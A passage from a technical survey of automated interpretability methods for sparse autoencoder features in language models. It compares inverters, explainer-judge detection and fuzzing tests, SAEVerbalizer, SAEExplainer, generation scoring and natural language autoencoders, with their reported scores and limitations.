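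Taken literally, the conjecture is false, because the encoder direction, the bias and the subject model together determine exactly which texts activate a feature. Someone with unlimited computing power could find them all by testing every text. The conjecture makes more sense as a claim about what a model can infer from a direction without testing texts. For instance, the direction of a list feature may include a component that the subject model's earlier layers produce only after three list items. An inverter would have to identify both this component and the arrangement of text that produces it.

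The kinds of features that the MAEM misses fit this version of the conjecture. The MAEM usually gets topics and words right but often fails when the arrangement of the text matters. However, there are other explanations for this pattern.

One possible explanation is that the training did not teach the inverter to write structured text. The supervised examples were at most 64 tokens long, and the later reward slightly favoured short texts, which discourages long lists and templates. *MAEMM*, the code repository for an earlier version of the inverter, recommends adding activations from much longer texts as an easy way to cover features that fire only at long range. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the corpus peaks for the 512 features come from 64-token passages that the subject model processed separately.

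The inverter may also settle on one kind of text too early. The repository describes a bonus for texts that activate the same direction in different ways, which increased diversity by about 11% and reduced the cosine by about 2%. The bonus needs a fluency check, because otherwise the inverter learns to earn it with meaningless text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues don't list this bonus among the training settings of the final MAEM, but the corpus-informed writer's results suggest that more variety would help.

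Direct search also starts from a direction but can test thousands of texts. It too misses many features, and *ADAPT* attributes these misses to searches that get stuck. Repeated GCG runs from the same starting text typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the strongest known activation. *ADAPT* keeps several independent groups of texts and begins by building them up from likely next words. It achieved a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of 486 features. Both methods targeted the same features, so many of GCG's weaker results came from the search and not from a lack of information. The same could be true of the MAEM, although nobody has run *ADAPT* on the features it misses.

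There is also some evidence that other models can have an advantage. In a separate experiment, De Schamphelaere and colleagues used 92 questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. For example, answering a question about the capital of the largest island nation requires identifying the country. From a single activation at the end of the question, the NLA named the intermediate fact for 81.5% of the questions and the MAEM for 50.0%. The NLA's outputs were about four times as long, but it still reached 67.4% when the researchers cut them to 64 tokens. The experiment used natural activations and tested whether the outputs named a fact, not whether they activated an SAE feature. But it shows that a model with less direct training can recover information from a vector that the MAEM misses.

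The conjecture predicts that NLAs and other models that read activations will also do unusually badly on the features the MAEM misses. A good test would compare each missed feature with an equally frequent one that the MAEM activates. Otherwise, any method that does badly on rare features would seem to confirm the prediction. If the other models did equally well on both groups, the prediction would be wrong.

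Even a positive result would leave some doubt, because these models may all have seen too little structured text in training. The most convincing refutation would be a new inverter that receives only the direction and activates features for held-out templates, lists and number formats about as reliably as features for topics. A successful search with *ADAPT* would be weaker evidence against the conjecture, because it would show only that the direction is enough to find an activating text when one can test many candidates on the subject model. A model that writes the text without such tests might still fail.

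## Testing a description on text it was not written from

A language model called the explainer writes the description of a feature from examples. Text that activates the feature does not show whether the description is right about other text, so a judge, usually a language model, reads the description and predicts which passages in a new set activate the feature.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues introduced two versions of this test, detection and fuzzing, in 2024. Both replace the token-by-token predictions of Bills and colleagues' test with yes-or-no answers. Paulo and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no prediction captures most of the important information about an SAE feature, because the feature is inactive on nearly all text. A yes-or-no answer also takes much less computation, so researchers can test weak activations as well as strong ones.

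Detection works as follows:

1. The researchers run new text through the subject model and the SAE, and record the feature's strongest response in each passage.
2. They select some passages that activate the feature (positives) and some that don't (negatives).
3. The judge receives the description and the passages, but not the activations.
4. The judge labels each passage as activating or not.
5. The researchers compare these labels with the recorded activations.

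Fuzzing tests whether a description lets the judge identify which tokens activate the feature, which detection does not require. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are correct. For the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a correctly marked passage would highlight "stop" in "please don't stop now", while an incorrectly marked one might highlight "please". Paulo and colleagues note that a description can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection if it identifies the right tokens but not the right contexts. The description "the word 'stop'" has this problem because it leaves out the preceding "don't" or "won't".

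Researchers often report both tests as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (true-positive rate + true-negative rate) / 2

The true-positive rate is the share of positives that the judge accepts, and the true-negative rate is the share of negatives that it rejects. A judge that always answers "no" has rates of 0 and 1, so it scores 0.5, the same as random guessing, even if the test contains very few positives.

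### Choosing harder negatives

The score depends on the negatives as well as on the description. Suppose a test for the "stop" feature has 20 positives, of which 12 contain "don't stop" and 8 contain "won't stop", and 20 negatives. Random web passages would rarely contain "stop" at all. Close negatives would contain it in other contexts, such as "the bus stop was empty". A judge that applied each description perfectly would get these scores:

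| Description | Random negatives | Half random, half close | Close negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With random negatives, the over-broad description gets a perfect score and beats the narrow one. With close negatives, it does no better than guessing.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, therefore search for negative sentences that closely resemble the activating text. They report that these sentences are better at proving descriptions wrong and reveal biases in existing methods, which tend to write descriptions that are too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. They also propose splitting each description into components and refining it repeatedly.

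De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested descriptions with a different kind of close negative. Half of their negatives were texts that activated the feature, but not enough to reach its threshold. Such texts may still be about a subject unrelated to the description, in which case a judge can easily reject them.

### Separating the feature from its description

A low detection score can mean that the description is poor, the judge is weak, or the feature has no clear pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test the feature without a description. In their method, intruder detection, an evaluator reads five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth activates other features but not this one. The evaluator has to identify this intruder and would be right 20% of the time by guessing.

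They applied this to 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They served as the human evaluators and found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations. About a third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.85, though people usually did somewhat better.

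If evaluators can find the intruder but a judge can't use the description, the feature has a recognisable pattern and the fault probably lies with the description or the judge. Some patterns may also be easy to recognise but hard to put into a sentence. De Schamphelaere and colleagues deal with this problem by instead comparing several descriptions of the same features, so a feature without a clear pattern lowers the score of every method.

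### Descriptions from corpus passages and from generated text

De Schamphelaere and colleagues wanted to know whether their inverter, the MAEM, can replace corpus search as a source of examples. They used the same 512 features as in their activation test. For each feature, the explainer, Claude Sonnet 5, received examples from one source at a time, with the activating tokens marked:

- the 16 corpus passages that activated the feature most strongly, each from a different document
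- the 16 texts with the strongest activation among the MAEM's 64 texts for the feature
- four outputs from an NLA that received the same direction

The same language model then judged 40 new passages for each feature: 20 positives, 10 near misses and 10 passages with no activation. The researchers chose positives from four bands of activation strength so that they would not all be strong examples. To set a lower baseline, they had the model judge passages using a description of a different feature.

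| Source of the description | Positives accepted | Negatives rejected | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus passages | 70.8% | 91.2% | 0.810 | 0.775 |
| MAEM exemplars | 37.5% | 98.6% | 0.680 | 0.644 |
| NLA outputs | 37.3% | 96.3% | 0.668 | 0.639 |
| A different feature | 6.6% | 94.1% | 0.504 | 0.503 |

The detection scores follow from the two rates:

- Corpus passages: (0.708 + 0.912) / 2 = 0.810
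- MAEM exemplars: (0.375 + 0.986) / 2 ≈ 0.680

Given the corpus description of a typical feature, the judge accepted about 14 of the 20 passages that activate the feature and wrongly accepted about two of the 20 that don't. Given the MAEM description, it accepted 7 or 8 of the passages that activate the feature and almost none of the others. Descriptions written from the MAEM's texts are therefore too narrow, because they miss most of the passages that activate the feature.

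Random variation can't explain the gap. On the 453 features with both descriptions, the MAEM descriptions scored 0.132 lower on average than the corpus descriptions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.123 to 0.143. When the judge labelled the same passages again using the corpus descriptions, the score changed only from 0.810 to 0.811. With a new set of test passages, it was 0.797.

The MAEM's small lead over the NLA disappears when both are compared on the same features. On the 423 features with descriptions from both, the MAEM scored 0.003 lower, and the confidence interval for the difference lay within the 0.02 margin that the researchers had chosen in advance as too small to matter.

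De Schamphelaere and colleagues also skipped the explainer and gave the judge the NLA's own text as the description. The detection score fell to 0.533, and the judge accepted only 6.8% of positives, about as many as with a description of the wrong feature. The explainer could extract something useful from the NLA's outputs, but they did not work as descriptions on their own.

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to positives and negatives, although activating passages are rare in ordinary text. At the average rate of one firing per 2,048 tokens, spread evenly, about one 64-token passage in 32 would activate a feature, so 3,200 passages would include about 100 positives and 3,100 negatives. At the rates in the table, a judge with the corpus description would accept 71 positives and 273 negatives, so only 21% of the accepted passages would activate the feature. With the MAEM description, it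 would accept about 38 positives and 43 negatives, and 46% of the accepted passages would activate the feature. The true figures could be quite different, because half of the test's negatives were near misses, which may be less common in ordinary text.

Which description is better therefore depends on how it will be used. The corpus description is better for finding most of the passages that activate a feature. The MAEM description may be better for a researcher who needs to be confident that the passages it matches activate the feature.

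### Where the narrow descriptions fail

Part of the gap arises because the MAEM fails to activate some features at all, and an explainer can hardly describe a feature from texts that don't activate it. But De Schamphelaere and colleagues found lower detection scores for the MAEM's descriptions in all four quartiles of activation density, including the three in which the best of its eight texts activated features 97–98% of the time.

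The loss also occurs at every activation strength. With the MAEM descriptions, the judge accepted 27 percentage points fewer positives in the weakest band, 37 and 34 points fewer in the two middle bands, and 29 points fewer in the strongest. Even in the strongest band, the MAEM's texts evidently cover only part of what activates a typical feature.

Weak activations are difficult for corpus descriptions too. Using these descriptions, the judge accepted only 37% of the positives in the weakest band. One likely reason is that the explainer saw only the 16 strongest passages. Paulo and colleagues had already found that descriptions written from such samples can miss weaker activations. Paulo and Belrose found further evidence that weak and strong activations differ when they showed a language model four passages from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations and one from the weakest tenth.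 The model identified the weak one 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Sampling from the whole range might therefore improve the corpus descriptions, and the same could be true of MAEM exemplars.

### Measuring the variety of the exemplars

De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that the MAEM's descriptions are narrow because its texts are too similar. They measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different texts a set effectively contains. A small language model turns each text into a vector that represents its meaning, and the researchers compute the cosine between every pair of vectors. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the resulting table of cosines, divided by the number of texts, then

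Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Two texts with a cosine of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so their score is about 1.4. Identical texts score 1, and completely unrelated ones score 2. For eight texts, the score ranges from 1 to 8.

The median score was 2.2 for eight MAEM texts and 2.9 for the eight strongest corpus passages. It was 3.4 for new examples that a language model wrote after reading corpus passages, and 2.0 for the NLA. The number of features behind each median ranged from 159 for the language model to about 2,000 for the MAEM and the corpus. A second model for measuring meaning gave higher scores but the same order.

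MAEM texts for the same feature tend to describe much the same situation in different words. For a typical feature, two of these texts shared only about 4% of their three-token sequences.

A set of texts unrelated to the feature would be highly varied, so more variety isn't always better. The versions of the MAEM that De Schamphelaere and colleagues retrained on rare features scored above 4 for variety, largely because they had stopped adjusting their texts to the feature. The researchers therefore also measured coverage. For each of a feature's other activating passages in the corpus, they took its similarity to the closest of the eight texts and subtracted the similarity expected from texts for a random feature. Coverage was 0.108 for the MAEM, 0.143 for the strongest corpus passages and 0.140 for the language model that wrote from corpus passages.

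The coverage result supports the explanation that the MAEM's texts represent only part of a feature's range. It also suggests that generated text can cover the range nearly as well as real text if the writer has suitable examples.

### Selecting more varied exemplars

A simple remedy would be to choose the most varied texts instead of the strongest ones. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried this with the same 64 MAEM texts per feature. They built each set of 16 by repeatedly adding the text that differed most from those already chosen. They measured difference in one version by the words in the texts and in the other by the subject model's activations.

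The detection score rose only from 0.680 to 0.694 with selection by words and to 0.690 with selection by activations. The judge accepted about 40% of positives, up from 37.5% but still far below the 71% for corpus descriptions. Even these small gains are uncertain because the researchers did not test them on matched sets of features.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that all 64 texts may show the same aspect of a feature. If so, selecting among them could not help much, and the variety would have to come from training.

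Nobody has yet shown directly that lack of variety causes the low scores. One could test this by giving the explainer the texts that a language model wrote from corpus passages. These texts are generated, like the MAEM's, but more varied. If the resulting descriptions were about as good as those from the corpus, lack of variety would be a more likely explanation than some other difference between generated and real text.

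### Two examples

Feature 39321 responds to "perpetuate". The corpus passages that activate it most strongly apply the word to conflicts and harmful stereotypes, while several of the MAEM's strongest texts apply it to earthquakes and geological faults. The explainer included these incidental subjects in both descriptions. From the corpus passages, it wrote that the feature fires on forms of "perpetuate", typically in text about negative conditions, stereotypes or inequality. From the MAEM's texts, it listed forms of "perpetuate" and related words like "propagate", in the context of self-sustaining cycles such as earthquakes.

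The MAEM description scored 0.88 on detection and the corpus description scored 0.72, a difference of about six passages out of 40. This may be because the judge rejected passages in which "perpetuate" had nothing to do with negative conditions, or because the mention of related words helped, but the published scores don't show which. The description from the NLA's outputs, which was about word fragments and unfinished sentences, scored 0.50. This example favours the MAEM, because De Schamphelaere and colleagues drew it from six features on which the MAEM's lead was among the largest.

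Feature 68830 shows the more common problem. The corpus passages report scientific findings, including genes linked to diseases, new genetic variants and the target of a cancer drug. The explainer described the feature as firing on words for scientific discovery, such as "identified", "found" and "revealed", often near lists of genes or numerical results. This description scored 0.88 on detection.

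The MAEM's four strongest texts were nearly the same sentence. In each, an analysis identified or uncovered "dozens" or "numerous" known items, usually chemical compounds. The explainer described this as a recurring template about computational analyses that find known and novel compounds. That description was accurate for the examples but much too specific for the feature, and its detection score was only 0.62.

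Yet the MAEM's best text activated this feature more strongly than any passage in the corpus (16.98 compared with 15.71). The higher activation did not make the examples more representative. This feature was also chosen as an example from 36 features on which the corpus description scored at least 0.25 higher on detection and also scored higher on fuzzing.

### Limits of the comparison

The test favours the corpus descriptions because the explainer's corpus examples and the judge's test passages come from the same kind of web text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues drew the two sets from different documents, but the sets may still share styles and subjects. They did not run the reverse test, in which a judge would try to recognise generated exemplars. This bias matters more for judging whether the MAEM reveals activating texts that a corpus lacks than for predicting a feature's behaviour on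 ordinary web text, which is what people usually use descriptions for.

The corpus examples also contained more text, about 1,021 tokens per feature compared with 545 for the MAEM and 687 for the NLA. More text may help the explainer find a general pattern. The effect may be small, because showing the explainer one NLA output gave a similar score (0.675) to showing it four (0.668). But the researchers did not test shorter corpus passages, which would have been the most direct check.

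Claude Sonnet 5 wrote and judged all the descriptions. Its judgements might be biased toward its own phrasing, or it might make the same mistake in both roles. Repeating the judgements shows that they are consistent, but not that they are unbiased. A different model or human judges could check for bias.

Refusals removed 56 features from the MAEM results but only 6 from the corpus results. Counting each refusal as a score of 0.5 widens the gap between the methods from 0.130 to 0.147.

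The negatives were also easy. The judge rejected more than 90% of them with every set of descriptions, although half were near misses. Negatives like those of Ma and colleagues would probably lower the scores of the broader corpus descriptions more than those of the narrow MAEM descriptions. But to eliminate the gap, they would have to reduce the corpus descriptions' true-negative rate from 91% to about 65% without affecting that of the MAEM descriptions. Changing the negatives would not affect the finding that the MAEM descriptions miss more positives.

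### SAEVerbalizer

A describer works directly from a feature's direction, so after training it can describe a new feature without searching a corpus for examples. SAEVerbalizer, the method of Meng and colleagues, learns from existing Neuronpedia descriptions.

Their main describer is a modified copy of Gemma 3 27B. It reads a fixed prompt that ends by asking for a concept. After layer 16, the program adds the feature's decoder direction to the residual vectors of the last four tokens:

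h′ = h + 0.2 n v / ‖v‖

Here v is the decoder direction and n is the average length of the four vectors. The layers up to this point stay fixed, so the direction keeps its original meaning. Training adjusts only the later parts of the model, which learn to produce the feature's existing description in at most 15 tokens.

To filter out inaccurate Neuronpedia descriptions, a language model compared each one with up to 12 activating passages. It rated, from 1 to 5, how consistent the passages were and how specific the description was. For training, both ratings had to be at least 4, and the description had to match at least 87.5% of the passages. A stricter "gold" standard required both ratings to be 5. The largest training set contained 48,000 features.

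Meng and colleagues then compared the new descriptions with Neuronpedia's on three sets of held-out features. They repeated the test on a smaller dictionary from the same layer, without any further training:

| Test set | Features | Training dictionary (262,000 features) | New dictionary (65,000 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training standard | 1,000 | 52.3% | 64.4% |
| Gold standard, whole dictionary | 1,000 | 56.1% | 65.9% |
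| Gold standard, early features | 200 | 80.5% | 56.5% |

Each percentage is the share of features for which a language model judged that the two descriptions agreed. The early features have low positions in the dictionary, and this kind of SAE prioritises them when it reconstructs activations. They may tend to be more general and easier to name, which would explain their score of 80.5%. But in the new dictionary, the early features scored lowest.

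Agreement on the other two sets was higher in the new dictionary, but its smaller size may explain this.

On the gold set from the whole dictionary, agreement rose from 1.2% for the untrained model to 41.3% after training on 1,500 features and 56.1% after training on 48,000. Agreement was lower at deeper layers. With 12,000 training features, it fell from 49.2% at layer 16 to 20.2% at layer 53 on the same kind of set. One possible reason is that fewer layers remain to turn the direction into words, but each layer also has its own SAE with different features.

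### Why agreement is weaker evidence

An agreement score does not involve the subject model's activations, so it can't show whether a description predicts them. Meng and colleagues recognise this and treat agreement as a practical substitute for correctness rather than proof of it. Their filter removes many bad references, but it relies on a language model's judgement and on passages that activate the feature strongly, so a reference that leaves out the weaker activations can pass.

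The definition of agreement is also loose. The judge was told to answer "yes" if two concepts meant the same, overlapped strongly or had a strong direct association, or if one was a subset of the other. If the reference for the "stop" feature is "the word 'stop'", a describer that repeats it gets full credit, and so does one that correctly writes "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'". Detection with close negatives would score the first description 0.50 and the second 1.00. Agreement therefore can't reliably detect descriptions that are too broad or too narrow, two of the most common errors.

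The untrained model scored 1.2%, which shows that the judge did not accept everything. A high agreement score is evidence that a describer has identified roughly the right subject. This is useful when the references are good, but it gives little information about where the feature starts and stops firing.

An agreement test also cannot score a description as better than the reference. For one feature, Neuronpedia's reference description refers to lasting, enduring and eternal states, while SAEVerbalizer's is "forever". The strongest token in the activating passages was always "forever", so the shorter description seems more precise, but the test can only count it as a match or a mismatch.

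### SAEExplainer

SAEExplainer, the method of He and colleagues, also begins with Neuronpedia descriptions, but then uses the subject model's activations to improve on them. After an initial round of supervised training, it proceeds as follows:

1. The describer writes several candidate descriptions of a new feature from its decoder direction.
2. Another language model writes several texts to match each candidate.
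3. The subject model reads the texts, and each candidate's score is the strongest activation that any of its texts produces.
4. The researchers pair the best candidate with one that scores clearly lower but is otherwise as strong as possible.
5. Training makes the better description in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

The improved describer then writes new candidates for a second round. The worse description in each pair is deliberately a fairly good one, so that the describer has to learn from plausible descriptions that fall short, not only from obvious mistakes.

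He and colleagues tested the method on two layers each of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their main measure was how often text written from a description activated the feature. SAEExplainer scored highest in all six settings, 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points above the best alternative. The alternatives included descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, SAEExplainer scored 46%, compared with 21% for the default Neuronpedia descriptions that had supplied its first training examples.

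That comparison shows another weakness of agreement as a measure. SAEExplainer improved on its references by departing from them, so a test of agreement with them would not have detected the improvement, or would even have scored some of it as error.

In one example, a default Neuronpedia description referred broadly to code and web development, and the text written from it did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's description named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and the text written from it produced an activation of 135.5, above the highest value of 80.6 in Neuronpedia's records.

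He and colleagues also checked for collisions, where features with very different directions receive similar descriptions. On 2,000 held-out features of Llama 3.1 8B, their measure of collisions was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. Vague descriptions such as "technical terms" cause many collisions, so the lower figure is evidence that SAEExplainer's descriptions are more specific. But a description that is too narrow, or wrong in a way that other descriptions are not, would also avoid collisions.

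The reward could encourage narrow descriptions, because a candidate needs only one strongly activating text to get a high score. SAEExplainer described one Llama feature as film titles containing the word "Hates". Text written to match this description reached an activation of 12.4, compared with a maximum of 3.0 in Neuronpedia's records. This shows that something in the description strongly activates the feature, but not that the feature is limited to film titles or to that word.

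In the MAEM comparison, the texts that activated features most strongly led to descriptions that missed most of the positives. Testing detection on ordinary passages would show whether SAEExplainer's descriptions have the same problem. The test should include passages that activate the feature weakly, to expose descriptions that are too narrow, and similar passages that don't activate it, to expose descriptions that are too broad. The same test could compare SAEVerbalizer's descriptions with those from corpus passages, provided that all the methods described the same features.

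## Turning a description back into text or an activation

In detection, a judge applies a description to existing passages. Two other tests turn the description back into an input or activation of the subject model. Generation scoring uses the description to write new passages, and reconstruction turns it into a vector that researchers compare with the original activation.

### Three versions of generation scoring

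The simplest version is EleutherAI's, which counts how many of ten passages written from the description activate the feature. The researchers hoped low scores would help them find context-dependent features whose descriptions omit the context. The count has no baseline, so a feature that fires in three of every ten ordinary passages would score about 3 even with an unrelated description.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, compare the written passages with random passages from a corpus. They call the result Clarity:

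Clarity = |2P − 1|

Here P is the share of pairs of one written and one random passage in which the written passage activates the feature more strongly. If the written and random passages produce similar activations, P is about 0.5 and Clarity is about 0. If every written passage activates the feature more strongly than every random one, Clarity is 1.

An SAE feature's activation is exactly zero on most text, so a practical version has to count a tie as half a win. Suppose a feature fires on none of the random passages and on a share p of the written ones. Then P = p + (1 − p)/2, and Clarity equals p. For a rare feature, Clarity is therefore almost the same as EleutherAI's score divided by ten. For common features the two differ, because Clarity removes the successes that any text would produce.

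In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) grade each description as pass or fail. From the description, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. The researchers take the feature's highest activation in each sentence and average these values within each group. The description passes if the average for the first group is higher.

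The study compared descriptions from three sources: the usual strongly activating corpus passages, and two lists of tokens that the feature makes the subject model more or less likely to produce. The first list comes from multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final residual vector into a score for each token. The second comes from forcing the feature to a high value and recording which scores change most. Neither list requires a search for activating text.

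| Material given to the explainer | SAE features, Gemma 2 2B | Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus passages | about 57% | 86% |
| Both token lists | 53% | 72% |
| Corpus passages and one token list | 67% | 87% |

The percentages are the shares of descriptions that passed. The SAE features come from the residual stream. The two columns are not comparable. A neuron usually has some non-zero activation on any sentence, so an unrelated description should pass about half the time. An SAE feature would usually stay at zero on all ten sentences, so an unrelated description would fail.

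The rule is also lenient. If each of the five sentences has a 20% chance of activating an SAE feature and the neutral sentences never activate it, the description passes 67% of the time, because one activating sentence is enough. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a binary rule may oversimplify how features behave.

### How the writer affects the score

Suppose, as before, that the "stop" feature fires on 20 passages in a test set, 12 with "don't stop" and 8 with "won't stop". Different writers might produce the following invented results:

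| Description | Writer's habit | Written passages that activate the feature | Real uses that the description covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "'stop' after 'won't'" | Follows the wording | 10 of 10 | 8 of 20 |
| "the word 'stop'" | Uses the word in many ways | 2 of 10 | 20 of 20 |
| "the word 'stop'" | Likes pleas and slogans | 7 of 10 | 20 of 20 |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | Follows the wording | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |
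| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | Paraphrases, as in "refuses to stop" | 6 of 10 | 20 of 20 |

The narrowest description gets a perfect score although it misses 12 of the 20 real uses. The over-broad description scores 2 with the writer who paraphrases and 7 with the writer who likes slogans. That 7 is higher than the correct description's score with the writer who paraphrases. Under Gur-Arieh and colleagues' rule, the over-broad description would pass about two-thirds of the time with the writer who paraphrases, and the other four combinations would nearly always pass.

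Detection on real activating passages would reveal a description that is too narrow, and detection with close negatives would reveal one that is too broad. To find out whether the writer caused the failure, researchers can give the same description to other writers. They can also give the writer real activating passages, as De Schamphelaere and colleagues did. If it then succeeds, it can write the necessary kind of text, so the description is more likely to be the cause.

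A description's length can also affect its score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions written from the combined raw material generally did best on their sentence test. They suggest that a longer, more informative description gives the sentence writer more chances to include at least one activating token. A description could therefore score higher by listing several guesses, even if most were wrong.

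### FADE's measures on natural text

Puri and colleagues do not rely on Clarity alone. Their other two measures of what activates a feature use real passages, some with strong activations and some with weaker ones. A language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the description, and the researchers discard the ambiguous cases. Responsiveness applies the Clarity formula to the remaining passages, comparing those that match the description with those that don't. Purity asks whether the strongest activations are limited to matching passages. It ranks all the passages by activation and computes

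Purity = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

At each cut-off j in the ranking, rⱼ is the share of matching passages found so far (recall) and pⱼ is the share of passages above the cut-off that match (precision).

In an example with 100 invented passages, the description is "'stop' after 'won't'". The feature's four strongest activations are, in order, on "don't stop", "won't stop", "don't stop" and "won't stop", and it does not activate on the other 96 passages. The two matching passages rank second and fourth, and precision is 0.5 at both ranks, so Purity is 0.5. Responsiveness is 0.97 because the matching passages still activate the feature more strongly than nearly all the others. Purity therefore shows that the description is too narrow, which Responsiveness and generation scoring would both miss.

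Generated text can also expose an error that natural text does not. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that fires on the idiom "under someone's belt" but has the description "belt". A writer given this description is unlikely to think of the idiom, so Clarity is low. Responsiveness and Purity are high, probably because most of the rated passages containing "belt" used the idiom.

Descriptions that score well on one measure may score little better on others. Puri and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that other researchers had selected by how well a language model could predict the neurons' activations from them. The top tenth by that score had only slightly higher Clarity and Responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and lower Purity. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions had slightly lower Clarity but much higher Responsiveness and Purity. They also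 found SAE features harder to describe than neurons. These tests used 1,000 random features from one layer of each model, and scores varied widely between features.

### Descriptions of what a feature does

A correct description of a feature's effect can fail generation scoring because the words a feature promotes don't necessarily activate it. This can happen with the feature that promotes words about reputation.

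FADE's fourth measure, Faithfulness, tests effects directly. The researchers set the feature to several different values while the subject model continues random passages, and a language model judges how often the described concept appears. Let R₀ be the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R the highest share at any other setting. If R exceeds R₀,

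Faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

and otherwise it is 0. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations at zero and 40% at the best setting, Faithfulness is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33.

To test how well a description captures a feature's effects, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplify the feature and, separately, two random features while the subject model continues three short prompts. A judge sees the three sets of continuations and picks the set that fits the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Descriptions from corpus passages did better on the sentence test, while those from token lists did better on this one, often by large margins in both cases. One feature fires mainly on text about business competition but promotes the concept of war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An adequate description of this feature has to include both what it fires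 on and what it promotes.

The token lists also activated features that had seemed dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B for which Neuronpedia had no activating text. For each feature, they tried 150 sentences that a language model wrote from the token-based description and 1,450 random combinations of the listed tokens. These inputs activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the feed-forward-layer features at least once.

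This shows that a corpus can miss inputs that activate a feature, but it provides less evidence about descriptions. The written sentences accounted for only 12% of the successes, while 73% came from a single listed token directly after the beginning-of-text marker. Ordinary text rarely consists of one token, so these activations may not show what the feature does in normal use.

### From words back to a vector

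Generation scoring returns a description to the model as text. An NLA instead converts it directly into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the half that writes the words the activation verbalizer and the half that reads them the activation reconstructor. Both start as copies of the subject model, and each training step works as follows:

1. The subject model reads some text, and the program records the residual vector h at one token, scaled to length 1.
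2. The program inserts a rescaled copy of h into the verbaliser's prompt, in place of a token's embedding.
3. The verbaliser writes an explanation z, typically about 500 tokens long.
4. The reconstructor reads z without seeing h. It has only the subject model's layers up to the one that h came from, plus a learned linear map that turns its last vector into a reconstruction ĥ.
5. The squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² measures the loss.

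The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of separate words, which gradients can't pass through. For the published NLAs on open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation, and training favours those that give the smallest reconstruction error. A penalty for moving away from the initial verbaliser helps keep the text readable.

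The verbaliser and the reconstructor each need supervised training before this joint training, because a verbaliser that has never received an activation as a token writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read text snippets and name the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

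An NLA is scored by the fraction of variance it explains, the same measure used for SAEs. The warm start typically reached 0.3–0.4, and the evaluated NLAs ended at 0.6–0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, joint training raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Gains slow as training continues, because the score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

An independent replication on Qwen2.5-7B used the published code and reached 0.70. Anthropic, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the method, had reached 0.75 on the same model with five times as many documents. The reconstruction results therefore seem repeatable, at least with the original code.

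### Whether the explanations are informative

The training objective rewards only reconstruction, so researchers need separate evidence that a description gives readers true information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks in which they knew what an activation should contain, such as user traits implied by the text. NLAs for three Claude models performed better on these tasks as explained variance rose. Some gains were small, such as the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification task.

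However, higher explained variance does not mean that one NLA is more informative than another. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest explained variance of the three throughout training but did best on four of the five tasks. The subject models also differed, so the comparison does not show why.

Researchers can also test an explanation by editing it. When Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When they added the difference at sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some completions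 were odd, but it shows that a change in the words can correspond to a meaningful change in the activation.

A harder test checks an explanation for useful information that the subject model does not state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by native speakers of nine different languages. Qwen3-8B could use the writer's native language to predict the next word, but its training as an assistant probably did not teach it to name the language it has inferred. The test needs a comparison with a model that reads the essay directly, because that model might guess the language without access to Qwen's activations.

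Good reconstruction may also show only that the words identify the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as evidence that the cycle between words and activations works, "not that the descriptions are good". Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, classified the same activations better.

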